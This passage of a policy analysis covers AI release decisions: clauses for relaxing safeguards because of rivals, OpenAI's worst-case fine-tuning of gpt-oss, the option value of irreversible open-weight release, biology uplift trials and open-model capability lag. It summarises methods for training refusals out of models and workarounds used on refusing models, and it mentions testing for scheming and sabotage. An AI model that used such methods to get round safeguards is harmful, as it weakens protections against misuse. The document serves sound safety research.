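Before relaxing its safeguards because of a rival, a company has to judge that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not meaningfully raise total risk. Williams and colleagues found no framework that explained how a company would make these judgments.

Companies find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections although it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's closed model, a company may have to rely on published scores, which can come from different tests or exaggerate performance. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Open-weight models are easier to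 assess because the company can run its own tests on them.

A company comparing safeguards risks underestimating its rival's. Developers keep some protections secret, and an outsider can't detect all of them by talking to the model. Different training methods can also give equal protection. According to Williams and colleagues, companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards. Open weights simplify this problem too, since users can train the refusals away.

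The judgment about total risk is the hardest. OpenAI's clause allows no "meaningful" increase and Anthropic's 2025 clause referred to a "small" one, but neither company defined its term numerically. That judgment also depends on the conditions discussed in the previous section, such as whether criminals already know about the rival's model.

A company could make these mistakes in either direction, but commercial pressure encourages it to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'. Even a company with a 90% chance of getting each judgment right would get all three right only about 73% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

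### How standards could slip

Williams and colleagues warn that these clauses could lead to either the sudden "race to the bottom" or the gradual "boiling frog" erosion described in the previous section. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent the sudden form, but it sets no minimum level of protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 25% and still keep the promise. If the rival is an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, almost any protection would be enough. The real limit is therefore OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, which is the judgment a company is least able to check.

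The Frontier Model Forum, which calls the gradual form "risk creep", suggested that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as the prevailing ones and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would discourage a company from falling below its peers, but the prevailing standard could still fall if a company broke the commitment.

Liability might slow either process. Williams and colleagues point out that if a company recognised a danger, guarded against it and later weakened its protections because of a competitor, it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

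### What the EU Code of Practice allows

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows one version of the comparison with rivals. Williams and colleagues read its security commitment, which mainly concerns protecting unreleased weights from theft, as permitting companies to assess security risks relative to open models. The research organisation METR (2025) published a template policy drawn mainly from the Code's chapter on safety and security. The template exempts a model from its security requirement if the model is inferior to at least one open-weight model on the market.

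The exemption is sensible for a single model, because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what anyone can download. But each stronger open-weight release can exempt more closed models, including models from companies that had no part in the release. A closed model that is worse overall could also be better than the open-weight model at one dangerous task.

Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the Code lets a company weaken its protections against misuse or accidents because of a rival. The Code does ask companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues say the margin should account for models improving after assessment, tests that fail to draw out their full ability, and people getting around safeguards. They found that companies often leave it out. A comparison between two models needs such a margin at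 least as much, because both measurements can be wrong.

### The companies' defence

The companies argue that one developer acting alone can achieve little. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can reduce the risk only so much if a rival's model is unprotected. Google says that some protections are effective for society only if the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic goes further in its 2026 policy, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

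This defence has some force for closed models, particularly where the company attaches conditions. Public acknowledgement gives outsiders a chance to object, and the company can restore a safeguard on its own service if a rival improves or new evidence appears. A developer that publishes weights because a rival did cannot restore safeguards afterwards, so the argument for temporarily relaxing protections on a service does not apply to open release. As with the asbestos mines, every company can make the argument about acting alone, so it works better as a case for common rules.

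Williams and colleagues suspect that cost matters too, although no framework gives it as a reason. Strict safeguards take time and money, but they can also attract customers and staff who value safety.

These documents record what each company permits itself to do, but none establishes that a clause has ever decided a release. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so its silence would be some evidence that it had made none. Google's passage includes no such promise, so the company could give rivals' models decisive weight without outsiders knowing. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which some developers pause while others continue without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

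### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The fullest public account of such reasons concerns OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. Developers had previously reported mostly how often their models refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of what the models can do after someone trains the refusals away.

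The team, all at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity, by solving hacking puzzles. They did not publish the resulting weights.

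In biology, they compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level of danger.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
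| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Significantly better than the rivals |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. In further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for those tests, so the baseline had already changed before the study was finished.

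In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model stayed below o3 on every test, and in simulated computer networks all the models scored zero unless they received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and struggling with tools. Their results show that gpt-oss was not very capable at hacking in mid-2025. They do not measure what it added to existing open-weight models, because o3 was the only comparison in these tests.

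The team concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. The strongest evidence against treating that addition as negligible is the troubleshooting test, where even the version without the extra training beat its rivals. Experts wrote the questions from protocols they had used themselves and that nobody could look up online, so the test comes closer than most to measuring practical help that a search engine cannot give.

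### Whether the comparison was even

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same adversarial training or tools as gpt-oss, and they acknowledged that this underestimates what those models could do in the worst case. The imbalance probably made the comparison more cautious for OpenAI's decision, because training the rivals too would have raised their scores and made gpt-oss appear to add less. The team used workarounds to get answers from rivals that refused. They also compared the released version of gpt-oss, without browsing, with the other open-weight models, and found that at least one of them already did about as well on most of the biology tests.

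Another choice that favoured release was to use a version of o3 without its refusals in the biology tests, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the closed model. This assumes that o3's safeguards fail completely. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against the opposite error, assuming that closed models are safe. If o3's safeguards stop some attackers, the scores understate the risk added by publishing a slightly weaker model without effective safeguards.

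The extra training may also not have brought out everything gpt-oss can do. The team had limited data and fairly simple tools, and noted that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. Some results had margins of error several points wide. The team also judged marginal risk only by test scores, though a model that is easier to run or fine-tune could add danger without scoring higher.

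The researchers say the study "contributed to" OpenAI's decision, but they don't say whether the company would have withheld gpt-oss if its rivals had been weaker. OpenAI treated gpt-oss as below the High level, so the stricter safeguards never applied and the company did not relax them because of a competitor. The model passed a test of absolute capability as well as a comparison with rivals, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI had judged it only against a shifting baseline.

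Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. An advocate of restriction could argue the opposite, that a developer unable to withdraw a model should give more weight to its absolute risk. The team partly agreed, warning that developers must also consider absolute risk, or the baseline ratchet could bring open models to High or Critical capability.

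## Decision analysis of a release that cannot be undone

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can ban an account, add a filter, fix a flaw for every user at once or shut the model down. It gives up these powers when it publishes the weights. Advocates of restricted release argue that this loss is a drawback separate from the harm the model is likely to do, and that a comparison of risks on the day of release leaves it out.

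### What a developer gives up

A developer keeps a little control after publishing a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it can work with the sites that distribute the weights to stop further downloads, and that companies hosting models for customers could help with monitoring because they know which models they are running. Neither measure affects someone who already has a copy, and users can pass copies to one another directly. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but Seger and colleagues note that people who exploit a flaw have a reason not to install the fix.

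The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests indirect substitutes for monitoring, such as watching how people abuse comparable closed models and tracking modified versions of the released model on public sites. These methods might reveal a new kind of misuse, but the developer could not cut off the people responsible. The framework calls open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

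### The value of waiting for information

In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value this kind of flexibility in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it when the value of preservation is uncertain. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but cannot get the natural area back after developing it.

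In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) summarise the finding that a decision-maker who ignores the chance of learning more will always understate the net benefit of preservation, and so lean too far towards immediate development. This holds even for someone who is not averse to risk, because the extra value of preservation comes from being able to act on new information.

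Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, it depends on the combination of uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and an opportunity to learn. Delay brings no benefit if waiting would reveal nothing new.

A marginal-risk assessment usually produces a single estimate from the evidence available before release. Two ways of releasing a model could have the same expected harm by that estimate but differ in value, because only a developer that has kept the weights private can respond if the estimate proves wrong.

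### A two-period example

Suppose a model produces 10 units of benefit per period if its developer publishes it and 7 if the developer restricts it, because fewer people can then use and adapt it. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and will cause 100 units of harm in the second period unless it is withdrawn. If it is dangerous, this becomes known at the end of the first period, in time to withdraw a restricted model.

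Publishing yields 10 in each period, minus the expected harm:

10 + 10 − (0.10 × 100) = 10

Restricted access yields 7 in the first period and 7 more if no danger appears. If it does appear, the developer withdraws the model and gets nothing in the second period:

7 + (0.90 × 7) = 13.3

A developer that fixed its plan in advance would miss this advantage. Keeping the restricted model running for both periods would yield 7 + 7 − 10 = 4, and shutting it down after one period would yield 7. Publishing would yield more than either. Restricted access is better than publishing only because the developer can look at the evidence before deciding what to do next, which adds 6.3 units to the yield of the better fixed plan.

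The order reverses if the chance of harm is 5%. Publishing then yields 15 and restricted access 13.65, because under restricted access the developer gives up 3 units of benefit in each period to guard against something fairly unlikely. The two options are equal at about 6.5%. Few people assessing a new model could tell a 5% chance of disaster from a 10% one, so the ordinary estimate of risk matters a great deal even when the analyst includes the value of waiting. The OECD describes a similar finding from a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered much less than the basic estimates of what the forests were worth.

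A developer that restricts the model at first can still publish it in the second period if no danger appears, and gain 10 units instead of 7. The expected value of that plan is 7 + (0.90 × 10) = 16 if the chance of harm is 10%, and 16.5 if it is 5%. Publishing immediately is then the best choice only if the chance of harm is below about 3.3%.

| Situation | Publish now | Restrict in both periods | Restrict, then publish if no danger appears |
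|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of harm | 10 | 13.3 | 16 |
| 5% chance of harm | 15 | 13.65 | 16.5 |
| 10% chance, equivalent open model already out | 10 | 4 | 6.7 |

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a company's commercial decision in much the same way. In each period, the company either opens its model irreversibly or keeps it closed and can choose again in the next period. A developer may therefore also have a business reason to wait, although the paper's analysis covers profits and not harm to the public.

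### First models and duplicates

The last row of the table covers the case where someone has already published an equivalent model. The harm then occurs whatever the developer does, so withdrawing the restricted model would prevent none of it, and the developer might as well keep it running. Restricted access in both periods yields 7 + 7 − 10 = 4, against 10 for publishing. In practice a duplicate would also bring fewer benefits, since users already have something similar, but publishing is still better if users gain more from it than from restricted access.

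The objection from irreversibility is therefore strongest for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of dangerous ability, and weakest for a duplicate. Many releases fall in between, because a rival may publish an equivalent before the danger is discovered. In the example with a 10% chance of harm, permanent restriction is better than publishing only if the chance of such a rival release is below about 35%. A developer that is only slightly ahead of its competitors has less to gain from keeping control than one with a long lead.

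### Whether restriction would reveal the danger

Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives at the same rate whatever the decision-maker chooses. This is doubtful for AI models, since publishing the weights lets many more people study them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models, argues that only direct examination of open weights let researchers learn how shallow trained refusals are.

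If restricted access revealed the danger in time only half as often, its value in the example would fall from 13.3 to 8.65, and publishing would be better. Permanent restriction is better only if the developer has at least roughly a 65% chance of discovering the problem. However, anything outsiders discover by studying published weights comes too late to withdraw that model, though it can help with the next one. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post about option-value reasoning in general, argues that delay often reduces total benefits gradually and can mean missing an important opportunity altogether.

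### Staged release

Staged release is an attempt to learn about a model's dangers before giving up control of it. Thinking Machines suggests starting with access through a service for a limited group, widening this to monitored access for the public, and eventually publishing the weights. The company argues that each stage can do some particular work:

- Early access gives defenders time to find weaknesses and patch their systems.
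- A fine-tuning service lets vetted defenders adapt the model for their own purposes while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can revoke access.
- Access to the model's internals lets vetted safety researchers study how it fails.
- Monitored public access shows how people try to misuse the model before the controls come off.

Thinking Machines says that each expansion of access should depend on evidence about the model and society's defences, so publication does not follow automatically. It leaves hard questions open, including what evidence would justify moving on, what should stop the process and how to measure whether defences are ready. Without answers, a developer could call almost any timetable a staged release.

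The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends full publication for models in the green zone of risk, restricted or staged release in the yellow zone, and suspension of release in the red zone. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 in this way, beginning with vetted security partners. If new evidence moves a model into the red zone after publication, the framework's only responses rely on the wider ecosystem.

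The length of a stage matters less than what defenders manage to do during it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which only selected defenders have access, followed by publication. The period gives them a real head start if they put protections in place before well-resourced adversaries obtain a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders deploy protections at an average rate μ, adversaries obtain substitutes at rate λ and the period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

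μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative values, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries just over a year, so a one-year period has about a 70% chance of success. If defenders instead take two years on average and adversaries three months, the chance is 11%, and extending the period indefinitely would barely improve it.

In practice, the delay before weights are published has varied widely. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model in 2019, whereas Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after opening access through its service. At Commey's illustrative rates, an eleven-day period reserved for defenders would succeed only about 7% of the time. Moonshot's hosted access was not reserved for defenders, so it may have given them even less of an advantage.

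When Commey compared policies using these illustrative values, a period for defenders followed by publication did slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards, and both did better than permanent restriction. Commey represented irreversibility as an assumed one-time penalty for publishing and did not derive it from what a developer might learn. The comparison therefore shows how such a penalty could affect the decision but gives little evidence of its size.

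### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company's founder, Mira Murati, was at OpenAI in 2019 when it initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). At the end of July, Thinking Machines explained its decision about Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small.

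The company asks two questions before publishing weights. The first is whether the model is safe, which depends on which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can use it and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. The second is whether the ecosystem is ready, which depends on whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers are developing better defences. A model that fails today could therefore pass later even if it hasn't changed.

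Thinking Machines' own evaluations measured the models' knowledge and practical ability in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tested responses to harmful requests more generally, including when a model could use tools, and compared responses to harmful prompts with responses to harmless lookalikes in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

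Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before its release:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders |
| FAR.AI | Weapons and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

The third part was a fine-tuning study meant to draw out the worst the models could do. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

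This conclusion puts Inkling close to the duplicate in the worked example, where keeping the power to withdraw is worth little. The company also recognised that matching other models' abilities was not enough, and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility might make harm easier. But the decision rested mainly on the comparison with other open-weight models, so it tells us little about how Thinking Machines would treat the first model of its kind. The question about the ecosystem would matter most for such a model, and the company has not yet said how it would measure the answer.

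### Irreversibility in the 2024 framework

Supporters of marginal-risk assessment can reply that the 2024 framework already includes irrevocable access among the properties of open models. An analyst could also take restricted release of the same model as the baseline and treat the power to withdraw the model as an existing defence.

The framework allows analysts to estimate what the developer might learn after release and how much it would be worth to act on that knowledge, but none of its six steps includes either estimate.

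Permanence also has benefits. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents researchers from repeating earlier experiments. Published weights remain available as long as someone keeps a copy.

### Stolen weights and other substitutes

A developer can also lose control of a closed model if someone steals the weights or trains another model on its outputs. In the two-period example, a stolen copy that causes the same harm has the same effect as a rival's release. If theft is likely enough, the power to withdraw the model loses most of its value.

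However, a thief may not share the weights with everyone. Commey's model separates well-resourced adversaries, who can steal or build a substitute, from opportunistic attackers, who mostly use what is publicly available. With the illustrative rates, a well-resourced adversary has a 61% chance of obtaining a substitute within a year even if the developer restricts the model. That adversary's expected gain from publication is therefore only about 39% of the model's usefulness.

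The corresponding figure is about 50% for ordinary defenders, who are slower to find substitutes, and close to 100% for opportunistic attackers. The possibility of theft is therefore a better reply to worries about hostile states than to worries about people who could never break into an AI company. Commey stresses that nobody has measured these rates, and if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, publication can add more to the adversaries' abilities than to the defenders'.

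### When restriction is also hard to reverse

Keeping models closed could also cause lasting losses. Commey mentions that a provider could be compromised by attackers or captured politically, and that services many people rely on could all fail at once. Some advocates of openness fear a lasting concentration of power. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where a government that acts early cannot recover the money it spent and one that waits may be unable to reverse the warming.

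In the original example, restricting access in both periods is better than publishing by 3.3 units, so adding an expected permanent loss of more than 3.3 units from restriction would make publishing the better choice. Commey also compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent restriction ranked first in 25.8% of the cases where its own one-time loss was in the lowest quarter of the range, and in 12.7% of those where it was in the highest quarter. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities.

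The reply is stronger against permanent, industry-wide restriction than against one developer's decision to wait. A company that withholds a model for six months can still publish it afterwards, and people mainly lose the benefits they would have had in the meantime. If every leading developer withheld its weights for years, expertise and customers could become concentrated in a few companies, and publishing an old model then might do little to change that.

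## Trials of what models add, and how soon their results go out of date

A finding of low marginal risk describes one model on one date, but policies based on it can last for years and apply to models built later. Advocates of restricted release therefore object that a comparison made on release day can be accurate and still mislead policymakers, because stronger models are usually only months away.

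Two kinds of evidence bear on this objection. Uplift trials estimate how much the models available at a certain date improve a person's ability to do a harmful task. Measurements of capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, suggest how soon anyone will be able to download a better model.

### The first biology studies

The early studies concerned biological weapons. In the MIT study mentioned earlier, *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?*, Gopal and colleagues (2023) held a hackathon at which 17 people spent one to three hours asking two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The published version mostly refused, while one that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing gave some participants nearly all the key information. The study had no group that used only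 the internet.

Two trials in 2024 added that comparison. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research organisation RAND, describes one in which twelve teams of about three people planned an attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

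OpenAI ran a larger trial, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*. They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave a random half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

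These trials tested planning and answers to questions, so they provide little evidence about whether a model helps anyone do the physical work. They are also out of date, because by 2025 the best models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. GPT-4's results from early 2024 could not reflect that improvement.

### Why a null result does not prove there is no effect

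A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large. A null result, one that misses this standard, may mean that the model has no effect or that the study was too small to distinguish the model's effect from chance. The biologists in OpenAI's study scored almost a point higher with GPT-4, but with only 25 of them in each group, a real improvement of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

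Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A trial with 80% power misses such an effect one time in five. Power rises with the number of participants and falls when the outcome is rare, because the difference between groups is hard to estimate when each has only a few successes. This is a particular problem for research on catastrophic misuse, where the outcome that matters is a novice succeeding at something very hard.

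A null result is more informative when it comes with a confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A range from no gain to a 5% gain nearly rules out a large effect, while a range from a large loss to a large gain rules out very little.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, held in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

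The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off. Everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no laboratory protocols. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

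The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people with near-full attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

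The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, a difference of one person. It did better at growing cells, though the gap just missed the usual standard of significance among all participants and met it only among those with near-full attendance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the later tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

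The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices may not know enough to notice such errors. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in text.

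Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to complete the core tasks. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would do so. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Those surveyed underestimated the difficulty of the work and, as far as the trial can show, overestimated the benefit of AI. Advocates of openness can fairly cite this as a case in which informed people expected a large uplift and the experiment did not find one.

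But the low success rate also left the trial with little statistical power. It had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. The confidence interval for the main result runs from a drop of about three quarters in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

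The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The upper end of that range is better evidence for low uplift than the null result on the main measure, because it suggests that a very large gain from these models was unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

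The trial's control group had no AI, and the researchers blocked AI summaries in search results. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to the ordinary internet, which is a fixed baseline in the terms used above, rather than what one more open-weight model adds to a world that already has several. It tested only closed models, so its result applies to open-weight models mainly as a preview of what they would offer once they caught up.

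Hong and colleagues caution against using the result as a worst case. A determined person could have more than eight weeks, better tools or some training in biology. In other ways, the work was easier than a real attack, because they supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to carry one project through from start to finish.

### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

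*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, found a much bigger effect on work that people do at a screen. It compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also did better than experts using the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

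The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Besides knowing the right procedure, the laboratory participants had to handle equipment, keep cells free of contamination and recognise when something had gone wrong. An attacker would need to do all of this, so the laboratory trial is closer to the harm that people fear. But the computer-based study may give earlier warning, since a model would probably have to supply correct instructions before a novice could benefit from them in the laboratory.

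There are still few trials in physical laboratories. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* describes a small pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure using either ChatGPT o1 and the internet or the internet alone. Hong and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies as rare, and either short or limited to ten or fewer people.

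In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the participants were evidently not getting the best available help. Practice or better software could close some of that gap without any change to the models. The uplift from a given set of weights can therefore grow after release, and a measurement of low uplift can go out of date even for the model the researchers tested.

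### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers measure capability lag as the time between an open-weight model and the first closed model that performed equally well. The tests and dates they choose can change the result by several months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require a decade of cybersecurity experience. With five attempts at each task, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier.

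The other kind of test was an attack on a simulated computer network. In one example, a model must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model can stall from poor long-term planning even if it knows enough about hacking. Together, the two kinds of test gave a lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

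Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, used the group's combined score for cybersecurity. This index is separate from the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which merges the results of many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models over time. On the cybersecurity index, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

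Lags in general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, with a gap in score about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people.

The most recent estimate, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first equalled its score to when its weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo,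 the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

| Ability measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Short cybersecurity tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, best open-weight model | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Combined cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Combined general index, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
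| Length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General index, best open-weight model | December 2026 | About 2 months at release, 3 months a month later |

### Why the measurements differ

Some of the difference comes from when the lag is measured. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose by 29 days in 29 days, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it had equalled changed. A model's lag is shortest on release day and grows daily until a better open-weight model replaces it. An average over several months falls between the shortest and longest lags.

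A model can also be close to the frontier in general but further behind in one field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. So December's general figure of about three months does not contradict October's cybersecurity figure of six to seven months, and neither measures the lag in biology.

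The tests also differ in whether developers can see them. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so public scores may overstate how reliable some models are on unfamiliar work. The post also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but on Raschka's index R1 was 130 days behind at release, almost twice as far as Llama 3.1 405B had been the summer before.

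A lag in months also doesn't show how much open and closed models differ in ability, because the same lag means a wider gap if progress speeds up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, a closed model four months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as an open model can, and one seven months ahead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

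All these estimates count from a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, a company may have reached the same score earlier with a model it kept private. AISI's estimate also probably understates what open-weight models can do, because the institute made no special effort to get their best performance.

### Using closed models to forecast open ones

If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by a few months, the best closed model of today indicates what anyone will be able to download fairly soon:

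expected date of an open equivalent = date of the closed model + lag

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which is AISI's figure, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early August and early November. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities had arrived, and gave GLM-5.3 as their example.

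The forecast would have been about right, but AISI had advised against making it. It wrote in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had recorded. A lag measured during steady progress may not apply to an advance that depends on a new technique or a much larger model. One correct forecast is also weak evidence, especially since the match depends on which abilities people compare.

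Forecasts that extend a trend in the lag are even riskier. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on a general index from Artificial Analysis, and the line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe the result, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on another Artificial Analysis index.

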